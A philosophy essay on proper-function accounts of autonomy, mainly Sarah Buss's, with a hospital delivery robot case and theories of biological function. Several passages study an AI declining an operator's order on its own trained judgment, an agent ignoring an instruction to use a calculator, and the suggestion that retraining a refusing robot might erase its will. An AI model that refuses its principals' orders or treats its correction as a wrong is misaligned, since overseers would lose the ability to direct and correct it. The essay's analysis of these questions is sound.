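# Telling malfunction from autonomous action in artefacts: proper-function accounts of autonomy

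## The question and four versions of one case

People use the word "autonomous" for a person who runs her own life and for a machine that runs without an operator. Philosophers mostly use it to mean self-government. An agent acts autonomously in this sense when she herself, and not something external to her, determines what she does. Some conditions inside a person, of which addiction is the standard example, seem to take away her autonomy even while she goes on acting. Proper-function accounts of autonomy explain such cases with the claim that an action is non-autonomous when malfunction decisively causes it. On these accounts, what counts as malfunction depends on how a being of that kind is supposed to work. The leading example is Sarah Buss's *Autonomous Action* (2012).

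Buss wrote about human beings, but artefacts (objects that people make for a purpose) are also supposed to work in certain ways, and their breakdowns are often more obvious than people's. This raises the question of whether an account of this kind could tell a machine's breakdown from something the machine did of its own accord.

A nurse tells a hospital delivery robot to bring a dose of amoxicillin, a penicillin antibiotic, up to her ward, and the robot confirms the order. Half an hour later, the drug is still in the pharmacy and the robot is at its charging dock. At least four histories could explain this.

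- Fault: a memory module has gone bad. The robot scores its options before it moves, and the bad module corrupts the scores, so that staying at the dock comes out above every delivery.
- Tampering: somebody outside the hospital got into the software overnight and rewrote the robot's stored priorities, with drug deliveries at the bottom. Every component works.
- Design failure: a programmer wrote a rule against entering a ward during an alarm. She had fires in mind, but her wording also covers a patient's call bell, and on this ward some bell is nearly always ringing. The robot follows the rule exactly.
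- Learned refusal: training left the robot with a lasting disposition, intended by nobody, to withhold any drug to which the patient's record shows an allergy. This patient's record shows an allergy to penicillin. The robot weighs this against the order and declines.

If the allergy is on the record in all four versions, we can't tell which history is true from the fact that staying at the dock was medically sensible, because in Fault the robot would have stayed there whatever was on the record. The words "weighs" and "declines" describe what agents do, and whether they apply to the robot in Learned refusal is part of the dispute.

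Roboticists have already met this ambiguity. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, quote an old joke by Cohen and Levesque about a household robot that agrees to fetch a beer, doesn't fetch it, and explains that it had intended to but decided to do something else. The owner treats this announced decision as a defect and sends the robot back to the manufacturer, and the joke leaves open whether he is right. The paper sets aside non-compliance caused by malfunction or operating error and studies deliberate refusal, as when a nurse robot ignores a request for water because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest. The opposite mistake is also possible. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, points out that a machine with no autonomy, which cannot disobey on purpose, may still look rebellious to an onlooker because it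 has misread an instruction.

Software agents raise the same puzzle. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a study of failures in the execution records of AI agents, describes a model that does a sum in its own text even though its instructions require it to call a calculator. If the answer is right, the lapse can look like a feature.

### Terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002, later revised by Buss and Andrea Westlund) defines an agent as one who acts, and an action as something the agent initiates, unlike a reflex, which merely happens in her. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (Spiegel 2024) explains that computer scientists count any system that turns what it perceives into outputs as an agent, even if its goals come entirely from outside, whereas philosophers usually require intentions and goals that the agent has deliberated about.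 In all four histories, the delivery robot is an agent in the computer scientists' sense, but whether it is one in the philosophers' sense is open.

"Autonomy" has similarly distinct senses. In the engineering sense, called operational autonomy, a system works without direct human intervention, which does not imply that it governs itself. Spiegel reports the complaint that this usage confuses autonomy with mere automaticity, but she thinks the boundary is fluid, since a learning algorithm depends less on its programmers than a coffee machine does. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, draws a comparable contrast between a fully autonomous agent, which can form and revise its own life-plan, and systems such as self-driving cars, to which people merely cede control over some domain.

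Wheeler treats both as matters of control, and for the machine case he starts from three measures proposed by Margaret Boden. On her view, an entity is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, the more those mechanisms arose within it rather than from outside design, and the more it can reflect on them and change them. Learned refusal scores higher on the first measure than Design failure, where a programmer wrote the decisive rule in advance. But Boden's measures apply to entities, not to individual episodes. A robot with a rich learning history and a bad memory module could score high on all three, and we would still not know whether staying at the dock this morning was its own doing.

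A thing's proper function is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to what it happens to do. A heart, for example, is supposed to pump blood, and it happens to make a noise. (Where the "supposed to" comes from is disputed, with different theories for organisms and for artefacts.) A malfunction is a failure to do what one is supposed to do because of one's own condition. A robot in good working order that is stuck behind a locked door is therefore not malfunctioning. Arguably, neither is the item in Design failure, which works exactly as its makers built it but does not serve their purpose.

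Outsiders can interfere with an agent in two ways. Manipulation changes the states from which an agent decides, bypassing her own control over them. If the robot is an agent, Tampering is manipulation, because the intruder changed its priorities and then left it to decide by them. Override skips the decision process altogether, as when a technician takes the remote control and drives the robot up to the ward. Slavkovik and colleagues use "override" more loosely. In their scheme, a person who contests a refusal supplies her authority and accepts liability, and the machine then deliberates again. This is closer to giving the machine a further reason than to overriding it in the strict sense.

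### What hangs on the history

The cases differ most immediately in what the hospital should fix. In Fault it should replace the memory module, and in Tampering it should restore the old priorities and find out how the intruder got in. In Design failure the robot needs no repair, and swapping it for another of the same model would not help, because the new one would have the same rule. The right response to Learned refusal is less clear, because the hospital could train the disposition away but might well prefer to keep it and have the robot notify the nurse next time. *Willful Disobedience* traces this kind of uncertainty to instructions that do not mark which parts are mandatory and which are advice.

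Blame also differs between the versions. It plausibly falls on the manufacturer or the maintenance staff in Fault, mainly on the intruder in Tampering, and on whoever wrote and approved the rule in Design failure. In Learned refusal nobody intended the disposition, and Spiegel singles out learning systems as a case where questions about responsibility are already hard to answer. Slavkovik and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which is an engineering proposal and not a statement of the law. A user may force a machine to do something it has refused as unethical or illegal if she understands which norm she is breaking and accepts the liability, but not if complying would endanger others around her. The amoxicillin endangers the patient and not the nurse, so the nurse probably could not override the refusal under this proposal. The proposal also depends on the machine giving reasons for its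 refusal that the user can examine, and in Fault the nurse would have only a corrupted score to examine.

The remaining difference is whether there is a will to respect. Some of what people owe each other has little to do with making lives go better. If you secretly add meat to your vegan housemate's stew because she needs the protein, you wrong her, even if it does her good. Mogensen (2025) uses cases like this in *Once More, Without Feeling* to argue that a being could have moral standing because it is autonomous, even if it has no welfare, meaning that its life cannot go better or worse for it.

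The argument runs through an imagined individual called Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot. Mogensen stipulates enough to make her autonomous:

- She guides her behaviour by rational reflection, including judgements about what is worth doing.
- Those judgements are reasonably accurate and coherent, and she responds to them appropriately.
- She is competent at finding out about her situation and her options.
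- She has the right kind of history. For instance, no value that she is unable to shed came to govern her behaviour through a process that bypassed her control over her mental life.

He offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and does not claim that any of them is necessary. None of them requires feeling. But Mogensen argues that, on most theories of welfare, a being without feelings cannot be benefited or harmed, because what is good for someone has to resonate with her at least to some degree. So Artemis could be autonomous and have no welfare. Mogensen does not think it would then be permissible to destroy any number of beings like her to give a hamster a berry, and he thinks their capacity to govern themselves best explains why not.

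Both halves of this can be challenged. Philosophers who think that things like knowledge are good for someone even if she feels nothing about them may reply that Artemis does have a welfare. That would weaken the claim that a being can be autonomous without having a welfare, but it would not remove whatever respect her autonomy calls for. The hamster case has a more serious limit. Mogensen adapts it from David Chalmers, whose version concerns beings that are conscious but emotionless, so the intuition doesn't automatically apply to a machine with no experience. Mogensen is tentative. He takes seriously the view that autonomy itself requires consciousness, for example because only a conscious perception can justify a belief about one's surroundings. He also considers the view that autonomy matters morally only in conscious beings, but worries that this amounts to prejudice against the unconscious.

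A delivery robot with one odd disposition about allergies is very far from Artemis. But suppose a later robot met her conditions. In Fault and Tampering, repairing it would serve its will by removing an obstacle to it. In Learned refusal, the same procedure would erase part of its will because the hospital found that part inconvenient. The distinction would therefore matter even to someone with no interest in liability. It is unclear, though, whether a trained disposition could meet the condition about history. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mogensen said he didn't know whether shaping a language model's values through training is manipulation of the relevant kind, and he noted that parents shape their children's values too.

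### Four families of accounts

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry sorts theories of autonomy into four overlapping families. On coherence accounts, an agent governs herself when her motive fits a mental state that represents her point of view, such as a desire about which desires to act on, a value judgement or a long-term plan. An addict who has no objection to her addiction therefore counts as autonomous. Accounts of responsiveness to reasons require that an agent's motives, or the processes behind them, respond to a wide enough range of the actual reasons for and against what she does. Accounts of responsiveness to reasoning require instead that she be able to assess her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires and adjust them accordingly, which she can do even if she is wrong about a great deal. Incompatibilists hold that no agent governs herself if causes beyond her control fully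 determine her motives.

None of these accounts sorts the four robots as one might hope. If the robot is a deterministic machine, the incompatibilist must treat all four alike. Coherence seems too easy to satisfy, because a thorough intruder could rewrite the robot's priorities so that they fit together perfectly. The same objection has long been made about people, since a brainwasher can implant an endorsement along with the desire. Responsiveness to reasons does rule out autonomy in Design failure, where the robot cannot tell a call bell from a fire. But Buss and Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubt that failing to respond to reasons removes self-government. Even if Othello was too jealous to respond to the evidence of Desdemona's innocence, killing her would still have been his own act.

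Responsiveness to reasoning comes closest, since one can say that the bad module and the intruder interfered with the robot's reasoning and that training, perhaps, did not. But every process of reasoning has causes that the reasoner did not choose, and Buss and Westlund object that an account is incomplete if it merely stipulates that some of them pervert the process, without explaining why those causes and not others. A proper-function account offers an explanation by identifying the offending causes as the ones that involve malfunction. Taylor (2015), in *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive*, sets out Buss's own version, which she calls the human flourishing condition. It holds that a human being fails to act autonomously if and only if elements or symptoms of human malfunctioning decisively influence her intention.

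### Spasm and compulsion

Malfunction can spoil behaviour in two ways that are easy to confuse. It sometimes produces what can be called a spasm, which is not an action, and sometimes a compulsion, which is an action but not an autonomous one. Buss and Westlund illustrate the difference by comparing a person who has Tourette's syndrome with an unwilling addict. They describe the outbursts of the person with Tourette's as neither voluntary nor actions. The addict acts intentionally when she takes the drug, perhaps after some planning, but she seems not to govern what she does. Theories that picture her as a bystander to her own motives make her too much like the person with Tourette's, and so fail to explain her case.

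The same distinction applies to Fault. Suppose the damage were in the circuit that drives the wheels, and a surge sent the robot rolling away from the pharmacy. The question of whether it acted autonomously would not arise, because it would not have acted at all. In Fault as described, the selection process finished. It compared the options, ranked one highest and carried it out, but the scores it used were wrong because of the damage. If robots of this sort can act at all, this one did, and its case resembles the addict's more than the spasm. A worse failure of the same module could make the case more like the spasm by stopping the comparison before it reached any result, even though the robot would stay at the dock in both cases.

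Buss's condition applies to intentions, so it assumes there is an intention for malfunction to influence. That is usually a safe assumption about human adults, but with a machine somebody has to show it first. The obvious test is whether a movement responds to reasons, as actions do and spasms do not. This test has a problem even when applied to living things. Buss and Westlund note that anyone who adopts it must conclude either that nonrational animals never act or that acting from instinct is acting for reasons, and they find both implausible.

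## Buss's account of autonomous action

An unwilling addict who plans how to get her drug exercises her agency rather well in one respect. If she still fails to govern herself, a lack of that kind of agency can hardly be the reason.

In *Autonomous Action*, Buss argues against the standard compatibilist theories, on which an agent can govern herself even if causes beyond her control determine what she does. Buss thinks these theories all treat an autonomous action as a more perfect expression of agency than other actions, which turns autonomous agents into "super agents". She proposes that autonomous agents differ from others in the "nonagential role" they play in forming their intentions. On this view, an action is the agent's own because of a fact about her, not because of some further thing she does.

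According to *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (Mitchell-Yellin, 2014), a reply to Buss, she makes three objections to endorsement-based theories of autonomy: they cannot distinguish autonomous agency from agency as such, they lead to a vicious regress, and they misidentify which actions are autonomous. The regress objection supports the idea that the agent's role is passive, and the misclassified cases introduce health into her account.

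### The regress of endorsements

Suppose Nadia is trying to eat less sugar but takes a second slice of cake. Is this her own doing, or has a craving got the better of her? On Harry Frankfurt's early theory, which Whittingham's *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy* sets out in detail, the answer depends on what Nadia wants to be moved by. She has desires about her desires, including about which of them should lead her to act. She takes the cake autonomously if she wants the craving to win, but not if she wants it to lose.

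But what makes that higher desire Nadia's own? The regress argument, as Taylor reconstructs it, runs roughly as follows:

1. An action is the agent's own only if she endorses the desire that produces it.
2. Her endorsement is itself another desire, or another act.
3. Merely having a desire is not enough to make it represent her. If it were, she would not have needed to endorse the craving.
4. So her endorsement settles the matter only if it too is her own, and for that she must endorse it as well.

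Theories based on the agent's history have the same problem. Mikhail Valdman holds that an agent acts autonomously when she has deliberated about whether the desire behind her action is worth keeping and acting on. But deliberating is also something she does, so it would take earlier deliberation to make it hers. Nadia would then need an infinitely long past instead of infinitely many desires. Taylor doubts that even an infinite series of desires or deliberations would help, because no point in the series would have more authority than any other.

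The coherentist can answer that the regress stops harmlessly at some privileged attitude, and Whittingham surveys several candidates. Frankfurt proposed a decisive commitment. Once Nadia has firmly committed herself to being moved by a particular desire, that commitment sets the standard, and questions about still higher desires no longer arise. Gary Watson thought this did not stop the regress and replaced higher-order desires with the agent's values, meaning her long-term ends and principles. This is the "Platonic Model" that Mitchell-Yellin defends against Buss. Laura Ekstrom chose preferences that the agent formed while seeking what is good and that fit with the rest of what she accepts and prefers. Frankfurt later turned to love, which limits what a person can bring herself to will.

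In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buss and Westlund reply that the privileged attitude would have to be one no agent can be alienated from, but people seem able to step back from all of these. A woman may conclude that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption and still be unable to recognise herself in doing it. She has made the value judgement, but arguably it does not represent her. They consider one possible exception, the desire to be a self-governing agent. But if that desire lies behind everything such an agent does, it is also there when she fails to govern herself, so it can't distinguish self-government from its failure.

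The coherentist need not accept this demand. People trust their eyes until they have a reason not to, and nobody thinks they must check each glance with another. Perhaps Nadia's commitment likewise represents her unless she actually steps back from it, whether or not she could. That seems a reasonable way to stop the regress, but it concedes a good deal to Buss. If the highest endorsement is Nadia's although she never endorsed it, then she did nothing to make it hers. So the coherentist also gives her a passive role, and the two sides now disagree only about whether what matters is that her attitudes fit together or that she is in working order. The regress argument can't settle that, so the dispute depends mainly on particular cases.

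Depression is probably the case that best suits Buss's account. Suppose a depressed teacher turns down a post as head of department that she has wanted for years. After a week's thought she has concluded that she would fail, which fits everything else she currently believes about herself. Buss and Westlund list depression, anxiety and fatigue among the things that can deprive people of autonomy, even if the person has considered her options thoroughly, endorses what she is doing and would have acted differently given a stronger reason. The teacher could meet all three conditions, and many people would still hesitate to call the refusal her own.

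There are other explanations of what depression takes away. *Depression's Threat to Self-Governance* uses melancholic depression to show that an agent may fail to form the desire she most wants to act on. She may want to want to see her friends, for example, but never form that desire. This explanation needs no standard of human health. It also raises a problem for Buss, whose condition is about the intentions people form, because someone who never intends to see her friends has no such intention for the illness to influence. Buss could say that she intends to stay at home instead, but lying in bed doesn't always involve an intention to lie there. Radoilska offers another explanation, which is meant to be neutral about values. She proposes that depression hinders autonomy in so far as it leads to "paradoxical identification" and disturbs the relationship to one's motives that normally makes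 one's initiatives autonomous. Either explanation might account for the teacher, but neither extends in any obvious way to fatigue or physical pain, whereas Buss offers a single explanation for all three conditions.

### What the agent contributes

Taylor calls a theory of autonomy active if it requires the agent to sanction her action, and passive if it doesn't. The label "passive" can mislead, because agents on such an account still deliberate, plan and endorse things, and doing so may be an important part of running one's life well. These activities just aren't needed to make the resulting action the agent's own.

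Digestion is a rough parallel. You digest your lunch, but it would be odd to ask whether you had authorised the process. It is yours because you are the organism doing the digesting. Reasoning is an activity in a way that digestion is not. But Buss's point is that when someone reasons her way to an intention, something has to make the power behind the reasoning her own, and more reasoning can't do that.

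Most people find it natural to think that someone governs herself to the extent that she sanctions what she does. Buss rejects this view, but so far she has said only what autonomy does not require, and she still has to explain what it does require. Taylor calls this the incompleteness problem. To solve it, Buss appeals to health. If she fails, her opponents may reasonably prefer to go on repairing the active theories, or conclude that human beings are never autonomous.

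### How an illness can be external to the person who has it

Illness usually occurs inside the body, so it is an unlikely example of an external force. "External" also cannot simply mean beyond the person's control, because everything she does has some causes she does not control, including her genes and upbringing.

Buss's argument rests on the kind of being a person is. "To be a human agent is to be a representative member of a species," she writes, as quoted by Taylor. On Taylor's reading, human beings have a characteristic way of functioning well, and they must satisfy basic physical and psychological needs to live even minimally decent lives. A condition causes or constitutes malfunctioning to the extent that it prevents someone from satisfying any of these needs. A sick person is no less human, but she is a less perfect representative of the species. When depression determines what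 the teacher decides, it therefore prevents her from expressing her identity as a healthy human being, and in that sense it acts on her from outside.

Buss accepts that a condition can be external to an agent even if it is long-standing and well integrated. A man who has been depressed since he was fifteen may have built his tastes, friendships and sense of humour around his depression, but it would still be external to him as an agent. Buss more or less has to accept this, because her account would become a form of coherentism if being well integrated were enough to make a condition internal.

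This is also the part of the argument most open to objection. The man might protest that the depression is who he is, and that the healthy person whose identity he supposedly fails to express has never existed. Perhaps the best reply on Buss's behalf is that every agent is an agent of some particular kind. The man is a human agent, and he can't disown the standards that come with being one. But that shows at most that being human is part of what he is. His departures from the human norm could still be part of him too.

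One can also turn one of Buss's arguments against her. She and Westlund suggest that responsiveness-to-reasons theories draw on the idea that doing something badly enough amounts to not doing it. Their counterexample is Othello, who remains the author of his crime. Buss then needs to explain why a person who functions poorly as a human being is not likewise the author of her actions.

On Buss's account, malfunction must concern what produces the reasoning, not how good the reasoning is. Othello's jealousy and hot temper are presumably within the range of ordinary human character. Psychiatrists call delusional jealousy "Othello syndrome". It sometimes follows brain damage, and a man who killed in that state might be just as unresponsive to evidence as Othello. Buss can treat the two men differently, which would be impossible on a theory based only on how they respond to evidence. This supports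 her account for people who would excuse the second man but not the first, though it will do little to persuade those who would judge both the same way.

Buss's account also risks circularity. If functioning well already includes governing oneself, Buss would be explaining autonomy by autonomy. Taylor treats autonomy as one constituent of human flourishing, which is more than the minimal good functioning that Buss requires, so the account isn't immediately circular. But it could become circular once someone specifies the basic needs. Taylor suggests Martha Nussbaum's list of human capabilities as one way to specify them, and that list includes being able to plan one's own life. To avoid circularity, Buss must be able to identify depression as a malfunction by something other than the loss of self-government, such as broken sleep or an inability to enjoy anything.

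### The human flourishing condition

Buss holds that a human being fails to act autonomously if and only if the decisive influence on her as she forms her intentions comes from "conditions that are elements or symptoms of human malfunctioning".

Because of the "if and only if", this makes two claims. Malfunction that decisively influences an intention always takes away autonomy, however carefully the person reviews her options and however wholeheartedly she endorses the result. And nothing else takes it away. Ignorance doesn't, and neither does weakness of will or having had an upbringing that one did not choose. (Buss brings manipulation under the condition by counting a working psychic identity as part of minimal good functioning.)

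The name of the condition is slightly unfortunate, and Taylor thinks "human functioning condition" would be better. To flourish is to live well, and most people who govern themselves aren't doing that in every respect. A lonely man who hates his job is not flourishing, but he can still resign autonomously. A minimal standard also suits the condition's purpose, which is to distinguish the agent from what interferes with her, because for that she only needs to be in working order.

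Taylor's example is a colleague called Mary, who is normally pleasant but one morning answers a greeting with a rude remark. The person who greeted her thinks that something must be wrong, because she doesn't usually act like this. Acting out of character is not enough to excuse anyone, since people can do it autonomously. If the thought that something is wrong does excuse Mary, there must be some deeper fact about the cause of her behaviour. Taylor doesn't specify the cause, so suppose that Mary is in severe pain from an abscessed tooth. The remark is still an action, unlike a groan, because she chose the words and meant them to hurt. But if the pain determined that she would make the remark, she did not make it autonomously.

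The word "symptoms" brings Mary's pain under the condition, because the pain is a symptom of a malfunction in her tooth. Her capacity to feel pain is working properly when it alerts her to the abscess.

The word "decisive" matters too. Suppose Mary has resented this colleague for months and resolved last night to let him know. The pain contributes by sharpening her tone, but her resentment had already settled what she would do, so she acts autonomously. A natural test is to ask whether she would still have been rude without the pain, if everything else were the same. This works well enough in simple cases, but it fails if the resolution and the pain were each sufficient to make her rude. Removing the pain would then make no difference, and we still wouldn't know which of them was decisive.

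Suppose Ruth has type 1 diabetes and manages it well with insulin. She gets two job offers, spends a fortnight comparing them, and takes the one nearer her parents. Her pancreas is malfunctioning throughout, but as long as her blood sugar stays in the normal range, this doesn't affect how she weighs the offers, and her choice is autonomous. Suppose instead that she signs the contract one afternoon when her blood sugar is so low that she is confused and irritable. She has the same illness and may sign the same contract, but if the low blood sugar determined her decision, it was not autonomous. Buss's condition can therefore distinguish between one person's autonomous and non-autonomous actions, which Boden's measures could not do.

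### Illness that seems to leave a choice autonomous

Buss can easily handle Ruth's diabetes when it plays no part in her decision. An illness is harder to handle when it does play a part and the decision still looks autonomous. Suppose a doctor tells Ruth that she has cancer and about a year to live, and she leaves her job to travel. Without the cancer, she would have kept the job. The cancer was therefore decisive by the simple test, so the condition would wrongly imply that she did not act autonomously.

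Buss needs to distinguish between illness as a fact that Ruth considers and illness as a state that affects how she considers facts. Only the second should count as a decisive influence. There is independent reason to draw this distinction. Ruth might equally have left her job to nurse a dying brother, and nobody would say that his illness made her decision non-autonomous. Her own cancer can enter her thinking in the same way. Some conditions, however, have both roles. Chronic pain gives someone a good reason to avoid long flights, and it also makes her less patient when she considers whether to take one. It may be impossible to say which of the two settled her decision to stay at home.

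Illnesses that seem to help raise a different difficulty. Suppose a composer who has always wanted to write an opera finally begins one because mild mania gives her the confidence, and she is glad of it afterwards. If the mania was decisive, Buss's condition implies that she did not begin the opera autonomously. Buss could accept this and add that something can be good for a person without being her own doing. Or Buss could say that the mania is not a malfunction as long as the composer goes on meeting her basic needs. But mania can worsen, and it would be strange if the composer's autonomy when she started work in March depended on whether she stopped sleeping in June.

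### Disability and neurodiversity

Many disabilities do not make a person less autonomous, even when health is the measure of self-government, despite the worry that this measure would count disabled people as less autonomous than others. Taylor gives the examples of blind people and amputees, who may depart from the norm of the species in some respect and still control what they do. *Autonomies in Interaction* makes a similar point by distinguishing functional autonomy, which concerns what a person can physically manage, from decisional autonomy, which concerns her capacity to decide. Someone who injures her spinal cord at work and has to learn to walk again has lost some functional autonomy, but her capacity for self-government is intact, and the people treating her should respect her decisions as they would any other patient's.

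That reply doesn't help with conditions that shape what people want. Advocates of neurodiversity hold that autism, for instance, is a variation in how human minds work and not a disorder. Consider an autistic woman who turns down a party invitation because she would much rather spend the evening alone with her collection of timetables. Her autism may well have decisively influenced this choice. If autism is a malfunction, she did not decline autonomously, nor did she act autonomously in much of the rest of her life. This is hard to believe and rather insulting. Buss can't avoid this conclusion by saying that autism is a deeply integrated part of the woman, because Buss has already denied that integration makes a malfunction internal.

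Buss could instead deny that autism as such is a malfunction, and her appeal to basic needs gives some support for this. An autistic woman who has friends, work and rest is meeting her needs, even if in an unusual way. But whether she can meet them may depend on her surroundings. If her employer moves her to a noisy open-plan office and she stops coping, it would be odd to conclude that she has begun to malfunction, when the obvious remedy is to change the office. Buss would have to judge people by how they fare in reasonably suitable surroundings, and then explain what makes surroundings suitable without simply assuming that they are the ones in which most people do well.

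Buss's condition also carries a practical danger, because whoever decides what counts as a malfunction also decides whose refusals deserve to be taken seriously. In 1851, the American physician Samuel Cartwright proposed a disease called "drapetomania", which supposedly made enslaved people run away. Buss's condition doesn't support his diagnosis, because there was no such disease and the people who fled were acting autonomously if anyone was. The danger is a reason to want strong evidence of a malfunction before discounting someone's decision, though it doesn't show that the condition is false.

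### Healthy states that seem to undermine a choice

Suppose a man sells the family house to the first person who makes an offer, nine days after his wife's death. On Buss's condition, he seems to have sold it autonomously, because grief is a healthy response to such a loss, even though his friends say that he wasn't himself.

Buss could accept that verdict. The friends may mean only that he decided badly, or would have decided differently a year later, and either could be true of an autonomous decision. Buss could reply in the same way about fear. A hiker who runs from a bear and leaves her companion behind is frightened in the way humans are supposed to be, and if she chose to run, it may be right to hold her responsible for it.

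Another possible reply is that grief and fear become malfunctions when they are extreme enough. *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry* draws a comparable line by describing mental illness in terms of impaired functioning and "unmanageable" distress, as opposed to everyday distress. This would cover a widower who has stopped eating, but it helps less with one who looks after himself and still sells the house. If we call his distress unmanageable only because it seems to be controlling his decisions, the argument is circular again, because we are using his loss of self-government as evidence of malfunction.

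Entirely healthy people may also lack autonomy because of what has happened around them. Whittingham cites Jonathan Lear's study of the Crow, a Native American people who underwent cultural devastation after European settlers moved into their territory. She uses it to illustrate how people can lose autonomy when they no longer have an adequate framework of norms for making decisions and building their lives. No malfunction in any individual Crow person explains this loss. However, Buss's condition concerns particular actions, and someone can govern each of her actions even though others have left her very little worth doing. Buss and Westlund draw a similar distinction when they note that governing oneself does not guarantee having the opportunities one wants. Whittingham's example therefore shows that an autonomous life involves more than Buss's condition covers, but it need not be a counterexample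 to the condition.

Fatigue and pain are more troublesome, because Buss can't so easily say that they leave autonomy intact. She and Westlund list fatigue among the things that can take autonomy away. But a junior doctor who can hardly think after twenty hours on the ward is tired because healthy bodies get tired. Similarly, a woman in labour might say something to her midwife that is as rude as Mary's remark, because of pain that is just as severe and just as decisive. If the birth is going normally, her pain is neither a malfunction nor a symptom of one. If we excuse Mary because she did not act autonomously, it seems arbitrary not to excuse the woman in labour for the same reason.

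The appeal to basic needs might save Buss's account here. Someone who is in agony, or who has gone too long without sleep, has an urgent unmet need, whatever the cause. By that standard both women are below the minimum when they speak, and perhaps the doctor is too. But this is no longer a test of whether the body is doing what it is supposed to do, since the woman in labour would pass that test.

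## How organisms come to have functions they can fail to perform

Whether labour pain is a malfunction depends on what human bodies are supposed to do, and philosophers of biology disagree about where that "supposed to" comes from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026), most want a theory of function to explain something, to distinguish real functions from lucky benefits (noses hold up glasses), and to allow for malfunction. Some would drop the last requirement, but Buss can't, because on her account malfunction is what takes away an agent's autonomy.

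Suppose Ines is walking at dusk when she is suddenly terrified and turns back for home. There is no danger on the path. In one version, she has mistaken a coil of rope for a snake. In another, she has seen nothing alarming and is having one of the panic attacks she gets several times a week. Most people would say that something has gone wrong with Ines's fear in the panic attack, but not when she sees the rope. A theory of function should either explain this difference or give a good reason to stop believing in it.

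### Contributing to a capacity

Robert Cummins's causal-role analysis (1975) is the simplest of the theories. It holds that a part's function is what the part contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart contributes to the body's capacity to supply its tissues with oxygen, and the valves contribute to the heart's capacity to pump. On this analysis, a part's function does not depend on any facts about evolution.

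Cummins's analysis has difficulty with parts that stop contributing. A heart with a hole in its septum, the wall between its two sides, may not move enough blood to keep a person alive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cummins's analysis implies that such a heart lacks the function of circulating blood, so it isn't failing to do anything it is supposed to do. Cummins accepts this and rejects the demand for an analysis of malfunction.

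The analysis also makes it too easy to find functions. During the panic attack, Ines's fear contributes to her capacity to have panic attacks, and a psychologist could study that capacity just as well as her capacity to avoid snakes. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object that a causal-role theorist has no principled way to separate functional contributions from dysfunctional or irrelevant ones. Carl Craver replies that background assumptions outside the theory determine which capacity matters. That may be fine for explaining how hearts work, but it doesn't help Buss, because whether Ines governs herself can't depend on which of her capacities somebody happens to be studying.

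### Selected effects

Larry Wright (1973) defined a thing's function by its history. On his definition, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts make a noise as well as pumping blood, but they are there because they pump, so pumping is their function. The definition is too broad as it stands. In a well-known counterexample, a laboratory pipe leaks chlorine and knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak is still there because it knocks her out, but nobody thinks knocking her out is its function.

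Selected-effect theories avoid the counterexample by requiring the explanation to appeal to natural selection. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defends the view that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Hearts exist today because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, so pumping is what hearts are supposed to do. A particular heart has this function because of its ancestry, whatever it can do now, so it is malfunctioning if its own condition stops it from pumping. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argues that theories without this historical element can't deal adequately with items that are unable to perform their functions.

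One objection is that William Harvey knew what the heart was for in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is offering a theoretical definition, not an analysis of what people mean by "function". Neander thinks conceptual analysis is worthwhile, but that it should analyse the concept scientists now use.

On a selected-effect theory, Ines's fear of the rope was probably not a malfunction. Suppose that an animal loses one unit of energy by jumping away from a snake and a hundred by being bitten. If jumping always works, the animal does best to jump whenever the chance of a snake is more than one in a hundred. It should therefore jump at something with a two per cent chance of being a snake, even though it will be wrong 49 times out of 50. Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with alarms that respond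 to burnt toast in order to have ones that never miss a fire. Natural selection has therefore probably favoured fear that often occurs when there is no danger.

The panic attack is more likely to be a malfunction, since nothing on the path gave Ines even weak evidence of danger. But the same arithmetic makes it hard to be sure, because a slight flutter in her heartbeat may have set off the fear, and an alarm that sensitive may have served her ancestors well.

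A trait's history may also support more than one function. Feathers could have been selected first for courtship, then for warmth, and later for flight. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes counting only recent selection. But if the snakes where Ines's ancestors lived have been harmless for the last ten thousand years, it is unclear whether her fear still has the function of protecting her from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a challenge from Christie and colleagues, who point out that whether a trait is beneficial often depends on how common it is. A nervous animal may be useful to a bold group but not to one that is already nervous. Okasha replies that the problem is less serious if populations usually settle into a stable mix of traits, and Garson replies that biologists often need to cite only part of what a trait contributed to fitness.

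Natural selection did not act on the fears that Ines has learned, such as her fear of the dog that bit her. Millikan says that items like this have "derived" functions, which come from the function of whatever produced them. Millikan notes that they too can fail to do what they are supposed to do, because the mechanism that produces them sometimes works in abnormal conditions. Bouchard and Garson have since proposed that persistence or retention within a single lifetime can play the part that reproduction plays in evolution.

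### Davies's objection

Paul Davies argues that selected-effect theories make malfunction impossible, although their defenders count the ability to explain malfunction as one of the theories' main strengths. His argument is that natural selection favoured hearts that could pump over hearts that couldn't, so only hearts that can pump belong to the type that has the function. A heart that can't pump falls outside this type, so it isn't supposed to pump and doesn't malfunction when it fails to. The theorist could widen the type to include every heart-like organ, but then the variants that natural selection eliminated would have the function too.

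If Davies is right, selected-effect theorists can explain malfunction no better than Cummins can. This doesn't trouble Davies, who thinks biologists can attribute functions without any notion of malfunction.

Part of the answer depends on when the heart lost its capacity to pump. A heart that pumped for sixty years before failing belonged to the type at first, even by Davies's test, and he would need a further argument to show that it left the type when it failed. A heart deformed since before birth is a harder case because it never had the capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies by adding a condition about structure. The deformed heart belongs to the type because it descends from working hearts and is still built largely as they were. This condition includes broken hearts without including every organ that vaguely resembles a heart.

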